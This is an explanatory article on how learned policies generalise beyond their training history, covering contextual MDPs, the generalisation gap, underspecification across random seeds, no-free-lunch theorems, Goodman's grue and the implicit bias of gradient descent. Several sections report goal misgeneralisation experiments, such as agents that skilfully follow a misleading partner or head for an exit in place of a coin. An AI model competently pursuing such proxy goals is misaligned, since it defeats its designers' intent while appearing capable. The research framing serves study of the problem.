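# How learned policies generalise to inputs unlike their training

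## Policies, training histories and unfamiliar inputs

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A chess program's policy maps board positions to moves, and a chatbot's maps the conversation so far to the next word. A learned policy comes from a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters of a neural network (the numbers that determine its output) until the network's actions fit a training history. The training history is all the inputs, actions and feedback used in training, in order. Generalisation is how the network behaves when people then use it on unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that the history does not contain.

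A policy's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict because its training history constrains it only on the inputs that history contains. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through a family of functions $f_\theta$, one for each setting $\theta$ of the parameters, for a function that scores well on the training data. Two settings can both score well there and give different outputs elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning whatever makes some functions easier to reach than others, and on luck, such as the parameters' random starting values.

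### Acting and learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out as a loop between an agent and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, its policy picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and sends back the next observation. It may also send back a number, the reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting state to an end, for instance one level of a game or one conversation with a chatbot. The return of an episode adds up its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

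$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so quick routes score a little higher than slow ones.

An observation often shows only part of the state. A door in a maze can look the same from several places, and the best action may differ between them. Many policies therefore take as input everything the agent has observed so far in the episode. A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the new state is the text with that token added to the end.

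There are three common ways to fit a policy to a history. In imitation learning, an expert shows what to do, and the learner treats each of the expert's choices as the right answer to a classification problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the usual version as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[\ell(s, \pi)\right]$$

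where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the expert visits, and the loss $\ell$ measures disagreement with the expert. The average runs over the expert's states, whatever states the learner later gets itself into.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The agent tries actions, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that led to more reward than usual. The agent receives feedback only on the actions it tries. The training history also depends on the policy, since an agent that never turns left collects no experience of what is on the left.

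Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned something else. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual sequence for language models. Pretraining maximises the probability of each next token in a huge body of text, supervised fine-tuning does the same for the responses in a curated set of instructions and responses, and a final stage, often reinforcement learning, optimises for some form of feedback. The first two stages are forms of imitation, as Murphy notes of pretraining. In the last stage, the reward may come from a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the pretrained model. A fine-tuned model's history therefore includes its pretraining text, and an input unlike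 the fine-tuning data may be ordinary in that text. Because the pretraining text is so large, it can be hard to establish that any input is unfamiliar to the model.

### A family of environments

Determining whether a test goes beyond the training history requires a description of everything that could have been in either. The standard description is the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses to organise the field. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state given only the current state and action. The contextual version adds a parameter $c$, the context, which determines everything about the environment except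 the set of actions. The context can be a random seed, an identification number or a list of physical constants. It stays fixed during an episode but may change between episodes. Each value of $c$ specifies one environment, or level, from a family. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

The designer of an experiment then chooses a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games whose levels a program generates from a seed, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and test on the full range of levels. The test is "zero-shot", meaning the policy gets no further training on the test levels. The same framework applies outside games. In medical treatment the context is the patient, and for a self-driving car it includes the city, the weather and the road surface.

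The generalisation gap compares the two sets:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

where $R$ is the policy's expected return, averaged over the contexts in the set. It is a convenient number and an easy one to misread. A policy that acts at random will probably score equally badly on both sets and get a gap of about zero. The test levels may happen to be easier than the training levels, or may pay rewards on another scale. And suppose policy A earns 9 in training and 6 in the test, while policy B earns 5 and 4.5. A has six times the gap and is still the better policy on the test levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting test performance first, with the gap as a supplement for people who need some assurance that a policy will not do much worse in use than it did in training.

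The framework does not guarantee that a policy will generalise. One can easily construct a family in which the training contexts carry no information about the test contexts, so successful generalisation depends on a further assumption about how the two are related. For language-model agents, similarity in appearance seems to be an unreliable basis for that assumption. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (January 2026) found that training on Sokoban, a bare box-pushing puzzle, carried over better to the science tasks of SciWorld than training on ALFWorld's more realistic household tasks did.

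The size of the gap varies a good deal too. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most agents that trained in one environment also improved in others, though by less. But when 7-billion-parameter models trained on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, their score on the simulated shopping site WebShop fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

A Procgen level from an unseen seed is about the mildest kind of unfamiliar input. The program that generated the training levels builds it from the same walls, enemies and prizes in a new arrangement. A policy that has memorised sequences of moves for its 200 training levels will still fail on it.

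Kirk and colleagues illustrate two harder cases with a simulator that has adjustable friction and gravity. In training, either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that appeared in training, but never together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 uses values outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to generalise correctly to such values. They think success will require something more, such as prior knowledge, a strong inductive bias or adaptation during the test.

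Problems can arise when two features that always occurred together in training later appear separately. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in mazes where the reward was at a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). The agent favoured colour over shape, although the training rewards gave no grounds for preferring either.

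The remaining kind requires no change in the environment, because the policy's own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states. An imitator that makes one mistake may reach a state the expert never visited, where it has no example of how to recover, and so it makes another. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, Ross and colleagues bound its extra cost over $T$ steps by $T^2\epsilon$, because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the policy would make one mistake on average on the expert's own states, but the bound allows a mistake at every step. That is the worst case. The formula for a sequence-prediction example they cite, where the policy's last output becomes its next input, gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

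Language models show a version of this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that they make more errors once their context contains their own earlier errors, and that keeping only the most recent turns in the context lets them continue correctly for longer on tasks that do not need the older ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the effect as independent of model size, though absent when the models reason step by step before answering.

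A policy's success can also lead it into unfamiliar situations. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes of a game in which it collects apples and picks up shields against monsters that chase it. Monsters were almost always present during those 25 steps. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples as a result.

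### Incompetence and the wrong goal

The shield collector could still play capably, unlike a policy that freezes or acts erratically. Another agent from the same work showed both kinds of failure. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance, earning reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a scripted bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle, losing reward throughout. The intended behaviour would have been to notice the losses, which were among its observations, and start exploring.

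Getting stuck is a failure of capability. Following the wrong partner is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one on unfamiliar inputs. Here, "goal" describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues do not require the network to represent a goal or have desires. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little tuning would get it to perform the task well.

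The distinction matters partly because a more competent agent can do more damage. An agent that stood still or wandered among the spheres would usually have scored 0 or 1, while the one that followed the bad partner scored far below zero. The distinction also affects the remedy. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that predicts the reward from each outcome. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures. If the second model is wrong, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the policy plans better towards the wrong outcome. The generalisation gap cannot distinguish the two failures because both appear in it as lost reward.

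### The coin and the exit

These ideas can be worked through exactly in a very small example, a simplified version of the video-game experiment CoinRun. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor and chooses once, left or right, after which the episode ends. It observes two cues, which side a coin is on and which side the level's exit is on. The designer wants it to fetch the coin, so the reward is 1 for going to the coin's side and 0 otherwise. The context is the pair of sides, which gives a family of four environments. The training history contains only the two in which the coin and the exit are on the same side.

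| Coin | Exit | In the training history? | Rewarded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | left |
| right | right | yes | right |
| left | right | no | left |
| right | left | no | right |

Each unseen input is a new combination of known features, since the agent has met coins and exits on both sides. It also separates cues that coincided in training. "Go to the exit" is called a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in the training history but not everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the true goal. Both levels in the history are non-distinguishing, so training on them can never penalise a policy for heading to the exit. In the other two levels, heading to the exit earns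 no reward.

If the two seen inputs are the training set and the two unseen inputs are the test set, a policy that follows the coin earns 1 on both sets and has a gap of 0. A policy that follows the exit earns 1 in training and 0 in the test, so its gap is 1. A policy that chooses at random earns one half on each set, so its gap is also 0, even though it earns half as much as the coin follower.

The learning method makes no difference. An expert who fetches the coin and an expert who only wants to leave would both demonstrate "left" on the first input and "right" on the second. A million more training episodes would not help, because they would repeat the same two inputs.

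## Finding the different policies that fit one history

The corridor has four possible inputs and two actions, so there are $2^4 = 16$ deterministic policies. A fitting policy is one that does as well on the training history as the policy that training produced. It must go left when both cues are on the left and right when both are on the right, but it can take either action on the other two inputs, so there are four fitting policies.

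| Fitting policy | Coin left, exit right | Coin right, exit left | Average reward on these two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the coin | left | right | 1 |
| Follow the exit | right | left | 0 |
| Right only if both cues are on the right | left | left | 1/2 |
| Right if either cue is on the right | right | right | 1/2 |

Nobody would design the last two on purpose, but the history contains no evidence against them. (Policies that choose at random on the unseen inputs fit as well, and there are infinitely many of those. The deterministic ones are enough for the argument.)

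A distinguishing input is one on which two policies that fit the history act differently. Suppose the designer adds one to the history, a level with the coin on the left and the exit on the right, where going left earns the reward. This rules out the second and fourth policies in the table and leaves two. An experimenter who watches the agent fetch the coin in this level might conclude that it follows the coin, even if its policy is to go left unless both cues are on the right. Those two policies differ only on the remaining unseen input, where the coin is on the right and the exit is on the left.

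*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible outputs and $m$ inputs in the history, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit. At any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them choose each possible output. For the corridor, $2^2 = 4$ policies fit, and two of them choose each output at either unseen input. Ten yes-or-no cues produce 1,024 inputs, and a history that covers 1,000 of those inputs leaves $2^{24}$ fitting policies, almost 17 million, when there are two possible outputs. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and machine-learning papers often call it underspecification.

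### No free lunch

A better learning algorithm cannot by itself solve the problem that many policies fit the same history. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their error on inputs outside the training set. He proved, roughly, that for any two algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected error on as many possible target rules as B does. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems.

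The corridor is small enough to prove this by hand. Suppose the designer's intended rule could be any of the four in the table. The history is the same under all four, so an algorithm that sees only the history must return the same policy whichever rule is intended. On each unseen input, two of the rules require left and two require right, so the returned policy is correct under two rules and wrong under the other two. Every algorithm therefore scores one half when averaged over the four rules. If A returns the coin follower and B returns the exit follower, A scores higher when the coin is the target, B scores higher when the exit is, and they tie under the other two rules.

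The result also covers procedures for choosing between algorithms. Cross-validation picks the candidate that does best on data held back from training, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, over all possible targets, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. He also finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation.

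Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past problems can't by themselves show what kind of rule to expect, because learning from them is itself a learning problem. Each completed problem is one input to a larger function, whose output is the rule that turned out to be correct. The same count therefore applies to the next problem in the series, so a learner needs some bias before experience can refine it.

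How much this matters depends on how the average weights the target rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that weighting all target rules equally assumes that learning is impossible, because the seen inputs then carry no information about the unseen ones, so it is no surprise that all algorithms tie. They also reject Wolpert's 1996 argument that the uniform weighting has a special status, and hold that he needs to justify it. In his later chapter, Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and denies that the theorems are meant as an argument for it.

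A weaker result holds without the equal weighting. Any algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, but they note that many standard algorithms also take a model, or class of hypotheses, that the user supplies. In the corridor, the designer might supply the assumption that the right action depends on only one cue. Then only two fitting policies remain, follow the coin and follow the exit, and one labelled input on which they differ decides between them. The assumption needs its own defence, but given that assumption, an algorithm that uses the label is plainly better than one that ignores the label.

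The theorem also doesn't cover familiar inputs. If 99% of the levels that the agent meets in use are of the two familiar kinds, the exit follower goes wrong at most 1% of the time. Most guarantees in learning theory are about this sort of average over all inputs, so they are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem but of little help when the rare input is the one that matters.

### Grue

The usual candidate for the missing bias is a preference for simple rules. An older version of the problem, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1954, shows why that preference needs careful definition. In the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman*, every emerald examined before some time $t$ is green. A thing examined before $t$ is "grue" if it is green, and any other thing is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before $t$ is therefore grue as well,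 so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same evidence. The next emerald examined after $t$ is a distinguishing input, because the first rule predicts that it will be green and the second that it will be blue.

Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on the language you start from. In ours, the definition of "grue" mentions a time, which makes the word seem contrived. Let "bleen" be the same construction with the colours exchanged. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen", which mentions the time too.

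The corridor has the same symmetry. Suppose the agent's input consists of the coin's side and a signal that is on when the coin and the exit are on the same side. The agent then needs only one feature to follow the coin, but it needs both to follow the exit, going to the coin's side if the signal is on and to the other side if it is off. An input consisting of the exit's side and the same signal carries exactly the same information, but makes following the exit the simpler rule.

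Goodman's answer was that people extend "green" rather than "grue" to new cases because only "green" has a long record of such use. He called this entrenchment. It describes what people do, so it offers little help with a neural network, which has no such record and builds its own features. A rule that sounds contrived in English may be easy for the network.

### Copies that differ only in their random seed

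Counting shows that different policies can fit the same history, but training might still produce the same one every time. The direct check is to train the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that sets things like the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

The best-known early check used BERT, a standard language model at the time but tiny compared with today's models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the starting parameters of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On new pairs like those in training, every copy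 was between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and two copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain rules of thumb fail. One such rule is that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. The rule often works in MNLI, but "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not entail "the pilot thanked the nurse". On swaps like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% depending on the copy, with a mean of 19%. On a category with prepositional phrases, it ranged from 4% to 76%.

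The copies behaved alike on some constructions. When the first sentence was passive and the second wrongly swapped who did what to whom ("the pilot was thanked by the nurse", "the pilot thanked the nurse"), all 100 copies scored between 0% and 4%. The seed determined how much a copy relied on word overlap in some constructions, while in others something common to all the runs made every copy fail. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same mixture of results, in which six types of network were trained on data deliberately made to fit two different rules. Some types learned the same rule on every run, while for others the rule varied between runs.

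*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the 100 copies fall into essentially the same two groups whether they are sorted by their success on the word-overlap pairs or by which low-loss region their parameters lie in. Moving from a copy in one region to a copy in the other means passing through parameter settings that fit the training data worse.

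D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of check into a general method in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a failure in which the best-scoring predictor has to use a misleading feature. For instance, a skin-cancer classifier came to rely on surgeons' ink marks around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy of a model should share a defect of that sort, whereas underspecification makes the copies differ.

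Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic, not a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. For illustration, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so early case counts cannot distinguish them. At the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair and less than 5% under the second. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on where it starts its search.

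D'Amour and colleagues retrained each network with new random seeds, confirmed that the copies scored alike on held-out data, and then applied stress tests. Some tests compared performance across subgroups of a test set, some used data from a shifted distribution, and some checked whether the output changed when they altered an input detail that should not affect it. Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Two copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs in a selected set of classes, and on 51% of photographs of the same classes in unusual settings. The second figure partly reflects lower accuracy, since two copies that both misclassify a photograph can easily choose different wrong labels.

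They also varied the pretraining seed, which McCoy and colleagues had held fixed. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. On a task of scoring how similar two sentences are, the models' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the gender that a model associated with a profession and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another, so the effect of the pretraining seed persisted through fine-tuning.

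Some of the spread in any such experiment is noise, because a finite test set contains borderline cases that some copies happen to get right and others don't. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated the size of this noise by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. With unlimited test examples, the standard deviation in test error would fall from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the smaller model, and from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one. Noise of this size is far too small to explain a spread from 0% to 66%.

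### The same check on recent models

The random seed can still affect how 2026 models generalise. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser built on a 2-billion-parameter language model six times, using a different seed each time and 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. On held-out audiobook speech, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The copy with the best score on audiobooks had the worst on Common Voice. With an 8-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

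All six runs began from identical parameters, so the seed could affect training only through the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With dropout turned off, 78% of the spread in the main measure of unequal treatment between ethnic groups remained. Ginjala and colleagues suspect the order of the data but do not call it the sole cause, because they did not control small differences in how the hardware adds numbers.

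Their changes to the training data are the most relevant to the corridor. Increasing the clean recordings from 100 to 460 hours multiplied the spread between seeds by 1.37. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once also increased the spread. It shrank when they used 960 hours that included recordings that were less clean. With six seeds, they could not conclusively separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, but the pattern is what one would expect if more data of the same kind doesn't rule out the rival policies.

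Text models show similar differences. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used Pythia, a family of small language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two sizes. The runs at each size differ only in seed. All the models were fine-tuned on the same invented facts about people, cities and countries, then tested on combining pairs of facts that they had learned only separately. Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared fine-tuning runs that differed only in seed, and their scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 benchmark questions.

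Other evidence suggests that models trained with different seeds often behave similarly. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, using three seeds and 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. Most results barely depended on the seed, and the exceptions tended to be phenomena on which the models were less accurate. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word predictions differed between seeds throughout training. Larger models' predictions converged again late in training, but smaller models' never did. Agreement was also more reliable for common words than for rare ones. Model size and plentiful data seem to reduce disagreement, but the speech results suggest that a good deal can remain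 where data is sparse.

### Why policies leave more room than classifiers

Reward constrains an agent only in the states it visits, whereas a classifier's training set is the same whatever the classifier does. Suppose the corridor has a side room with ten positions and four moves in each, and the trained agent walks straight to the coin without ever entering the room. There are $4^{10}$, or just over a million, policies that act identically in the corridor and differently in the room. They all earn the same reward, so further training cannot distinguish between them as long as the agent stays out of the room. The agent may have entered the room a few times while exploring early in training, but later updates to the network can change what it would do there, and no reward then corrects the change.

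Ebtekar and colleagues describe a toy version of evolution that works the same way. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that give the correct output survive. After three days, every survivor is right about the three inputs it has met. If the population started as a uniform sample of all functions, only 1 in 19 of these survivors gets a new input right on the fourth day, the same as chance, because selection acted only on the earlier inputs.

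Many goals can also produce the same policy. An agent might value reaching the coin at $w$ and reaching the exit at $1-w$, for some $w$ between 0 and 1, and always take the better side. On both inputs in the history, the coin and the exit are together, so one side is worth 1 and the other 0, whatever $w$ is. Infinitely many goals therefore give the same perfect record. On the unseen inputs, these goals produce only two policies, because the agent follows the coin if $w$ is above one half and the exit if it is below. An agent with $w = 0.51$ and one with $w = 1$ behave identically in all four levels. They would behave differently only in a new kind of level, such as one with two exits on the right and one coin on the left, if the agent counts each exit separately. The first agent would go right, because the two exits are worth $2 \times 0.49 = 0.98$ and the coin only 0.51, while the second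 would still go left.

Knowing everything a policy does on one family of inputs is therefore not enough to determine the goal outside that family. Assuming that an agent's goal has a certain form also narrows the set of candidate policies. With these weighted goals, for example, the two odd policies in the table can appear only at $w = 0.5$, where the agent is indifferent and has to break ties by some fixed rule.

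### Listing the rivals in practice

No one can list every policy that fits a real network's training history, but a developer can look for the important ones. A natural first step is to list the features that coincide in that history. For each feature the policy should use, the developer writes down others that could stand in for it and counts the episodes in which the two do not coincide. In the corridor, the count for coin and exit is zero. A small count is nearly as bad. If the coin and the exit are on different sides in 1% of episodes, a policy that follows the exit still collects 99% of the available reward, and a training run that stops slightly short of perfect reward may well produce that policy.

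A list like this contains only features that somebody thought of, and grue shows that others can fit the same history. Retraining can uncover some of these. The developer trains several copies with different seeds and confirms that they do about equally well on familiar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues also check whether the copies' performance on the stress tests correlates with the small remaining differences on familiar inputs. If it does, some copies may just be better trained, and the spread in stress-test results is weaker evidence of rival policies.

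If one run in ten ends at a different policy, ten copies will miss it with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, and thirty copies with probability 4%. Copies that share their pretraining also cannot reveal a choice made during pretraining, and repeating the pretraining of a large language model is expensive. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator because small changes to training do not explore all the predictors that fit the training data. Agreement between copies, such as the near-perfect agreement of McCoy's 100 models about passives, is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

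The last step is to search for inputs on which the copies disagree. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the developer can run all the copies on a large pool of unlabelled inputs and rank the inputs by the share of pairs of copies that act differently. With ten copies, an even split gives 25 differing pairs out of 45, and one copy differing from the other nine gives 9. Some disagreement is ordinary. The BERT copies, for example, differed on about 7% of familiar sentence pairs, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that the cases that split the copies evenly lay near a boundary the copies shared.

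If some copies have learned a rival policy, the disagreements should be more regular, with the same copies on the same side across many inputs that have something in common. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such patterns in the disagreements among 20 models fine-tuned from one pretrained BERT. The largest pattern accounted for 22% of the variation, and at its extremes it corresponded to gender stereotypes about professions. A developer can use a pattern like this to identify a feature to add to the list.

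Developers have to compare agents at the same states, because two copies that differ in their first move will soon be in different places, and their later actions will then differ for that reason alone. They should record the states that one copy visits and query the others there, and also start copies in places that none of them visits by choice, such as the side room. Some differences will be harmless, such as taking different but equally short routes to the coin, so developers should also compare where the copies end up.

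A person can then label the inputs on which the policies disagree most and add them to the history. In the corridor, the first label removes two of the four policies. The remaining two disagree on the other unseen input, so the person labels that input next.

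## Working out what the network and the optimiser prefer

A developer who has listed the rival policies still has to predict which one training will produce. That depends on the training procedure's inductive bias, which comes mainly from the network's architecture and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The architecture determines how many parameter settings implement each policy, and the optimiser determines which of those settings training reaches. One can calculate both for the corridor with the coin and the exit.

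### Gradient descent with one example

Suppose the game draws the coin larger than the exit, so the agent receives 2 for a coin on the right and −2 for a coin on the left, but only 1 or −1 for the exit. The policy multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and goes right if the sum is positive. When both cues are on the right, the input is $x = (2, 1)$ and the target output is 1. The level with both cues on the left has input $(-2, -1)$ and target −1, which gives the same equation, so one example is enough:

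$$2w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Infinitely many weights satisfy it, including $(0.5, 0)$, which uses only the coin, and $(0, 1)$, which uses only the exit.

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the loss is half the squared error, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1 - 2w_1 - w_2)\,(2, 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Every step adds a multiple of $(2, 1)$. Starting from zero with $\eta = 0.1$, the weights go to $(0.2, 0.1)$, then $(0.3, 0.15)$, and the error halves each time. The limit has to be a multiple of $(2, 1)$ that fits, and the only one is $(0.4, 0.2)$.

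These are also the smallest weights that fit the data. Any others have the form $(0.4, 0.2) + s(1, -2)$, and since the two directions are at right angles, their squared length is $0.2 + 5s^2$. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that gradient descent from zero on an underdetermined squared-error problem converges to the fitting weights of minimum length.

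When the coin is on the right and the exit is on the left, the input is $(2, -1)$, which the history does not contain. The output is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so the agent goes right and fetches the coin. But if the weights instead start at $(0, 1)$, the error is already zero and training never changes them. The output on the new input is then $-1$, so the agent goes left to the exit.

In the first case, training produced a coin follower because the coin's feature was larger. That feature supplied 0.8 of the output on the training example, and the exit's feature supplied 0.2. The coin's feature was twice as large, so it also got twice the weight, and its contribution, which is weight times value, was four times as large. If the game instead drew the exit at twice the size of the coin, the same procedure and rewards would produce an exit follower.

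In the second case, the starting point matters too. Of all the weights that fit the training data, gradient descent in this model reaches the ones nearest to where it began, so anything the training examples don't constrain stays as it was. This is relevant to fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model, and to agents trained in stages, where each stage moves the weights to the nearest point that fits the new data. Deep networks are harder to analyse because they learn their own features, whose sizes change during training.

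### Classification and the largest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$. Here $u$ is the output multiplied by the correct sign, so it is positive when the classification is right. The loss approaches zero as $u$ grows but never reaches it, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, even though only their direction affects which class the model picks.

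Soudry and colleagues worked out where that direction goes. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, the direction converges to that of

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{for every example } n$$

where $x_n$ stands for the input times its label, +1 or −1. This is the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It emerges because each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-u}$. An example with $u = 5$ pulls about 148 times as hard as one with $u = 10$, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction by themselves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the largest margin as the counterpart, for classification, of the smallest weights in regression.

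Unlike the regression result, the theorem holds from any starting point. In the corridor the maximum-margin direction is again $(2, 1)$, so even an agent that starts at $(0, 1)$ should eventually follow the coin. With a step size of 1, it switches from the exit to the coin on the second step. But the starting point can still decide the outcome in practice. An agent that starts at $(0, 10)$ needs about 76 billion steps to switch, because its loss is tiny from the outset and so is the gradient. Both agents choose correctly on the training levels throughout.

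Soudry and colleagues prove that this slowness is general. The loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only as $1/\log t$. They suggest that this helps explain why further training can improve a classifier that already makes no training errors. The slow convergence also means that two checkpoints with perfect training accuracy can implement different policies, and so may generalise differently.

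The result also depends on the optimiser. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the largest margin for a given sum of the weights' absolute values, instead of for a given squared length. In the corridor, this leads to the direction of $(0.5, 0)$, which gives the exit zero weight. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, a popular optimiser for deep networks, also change the bias. *Position* (2026) cites an extension of the maximum-margin theorem to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It also cites experiments on small image classifiers in which the margin, adjusted for the size of the weights, kept growing after training error reached zero.

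### Simple functions take up more room

The architecture has its own bias, which one can measure by choosing weights at random instead of with the optimiser. If both cues in the corridor have size 1 and the policy has a constant term $b$, it goes right when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is positive. When $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are drawn from the same normal distribution, about 30% of draws fit both training levels. Of those, about 36% follow the coin and 36% follow the exit. The rest split into two policies with about 14% each: one goes right if either cue is on the right, and the other only if both are.

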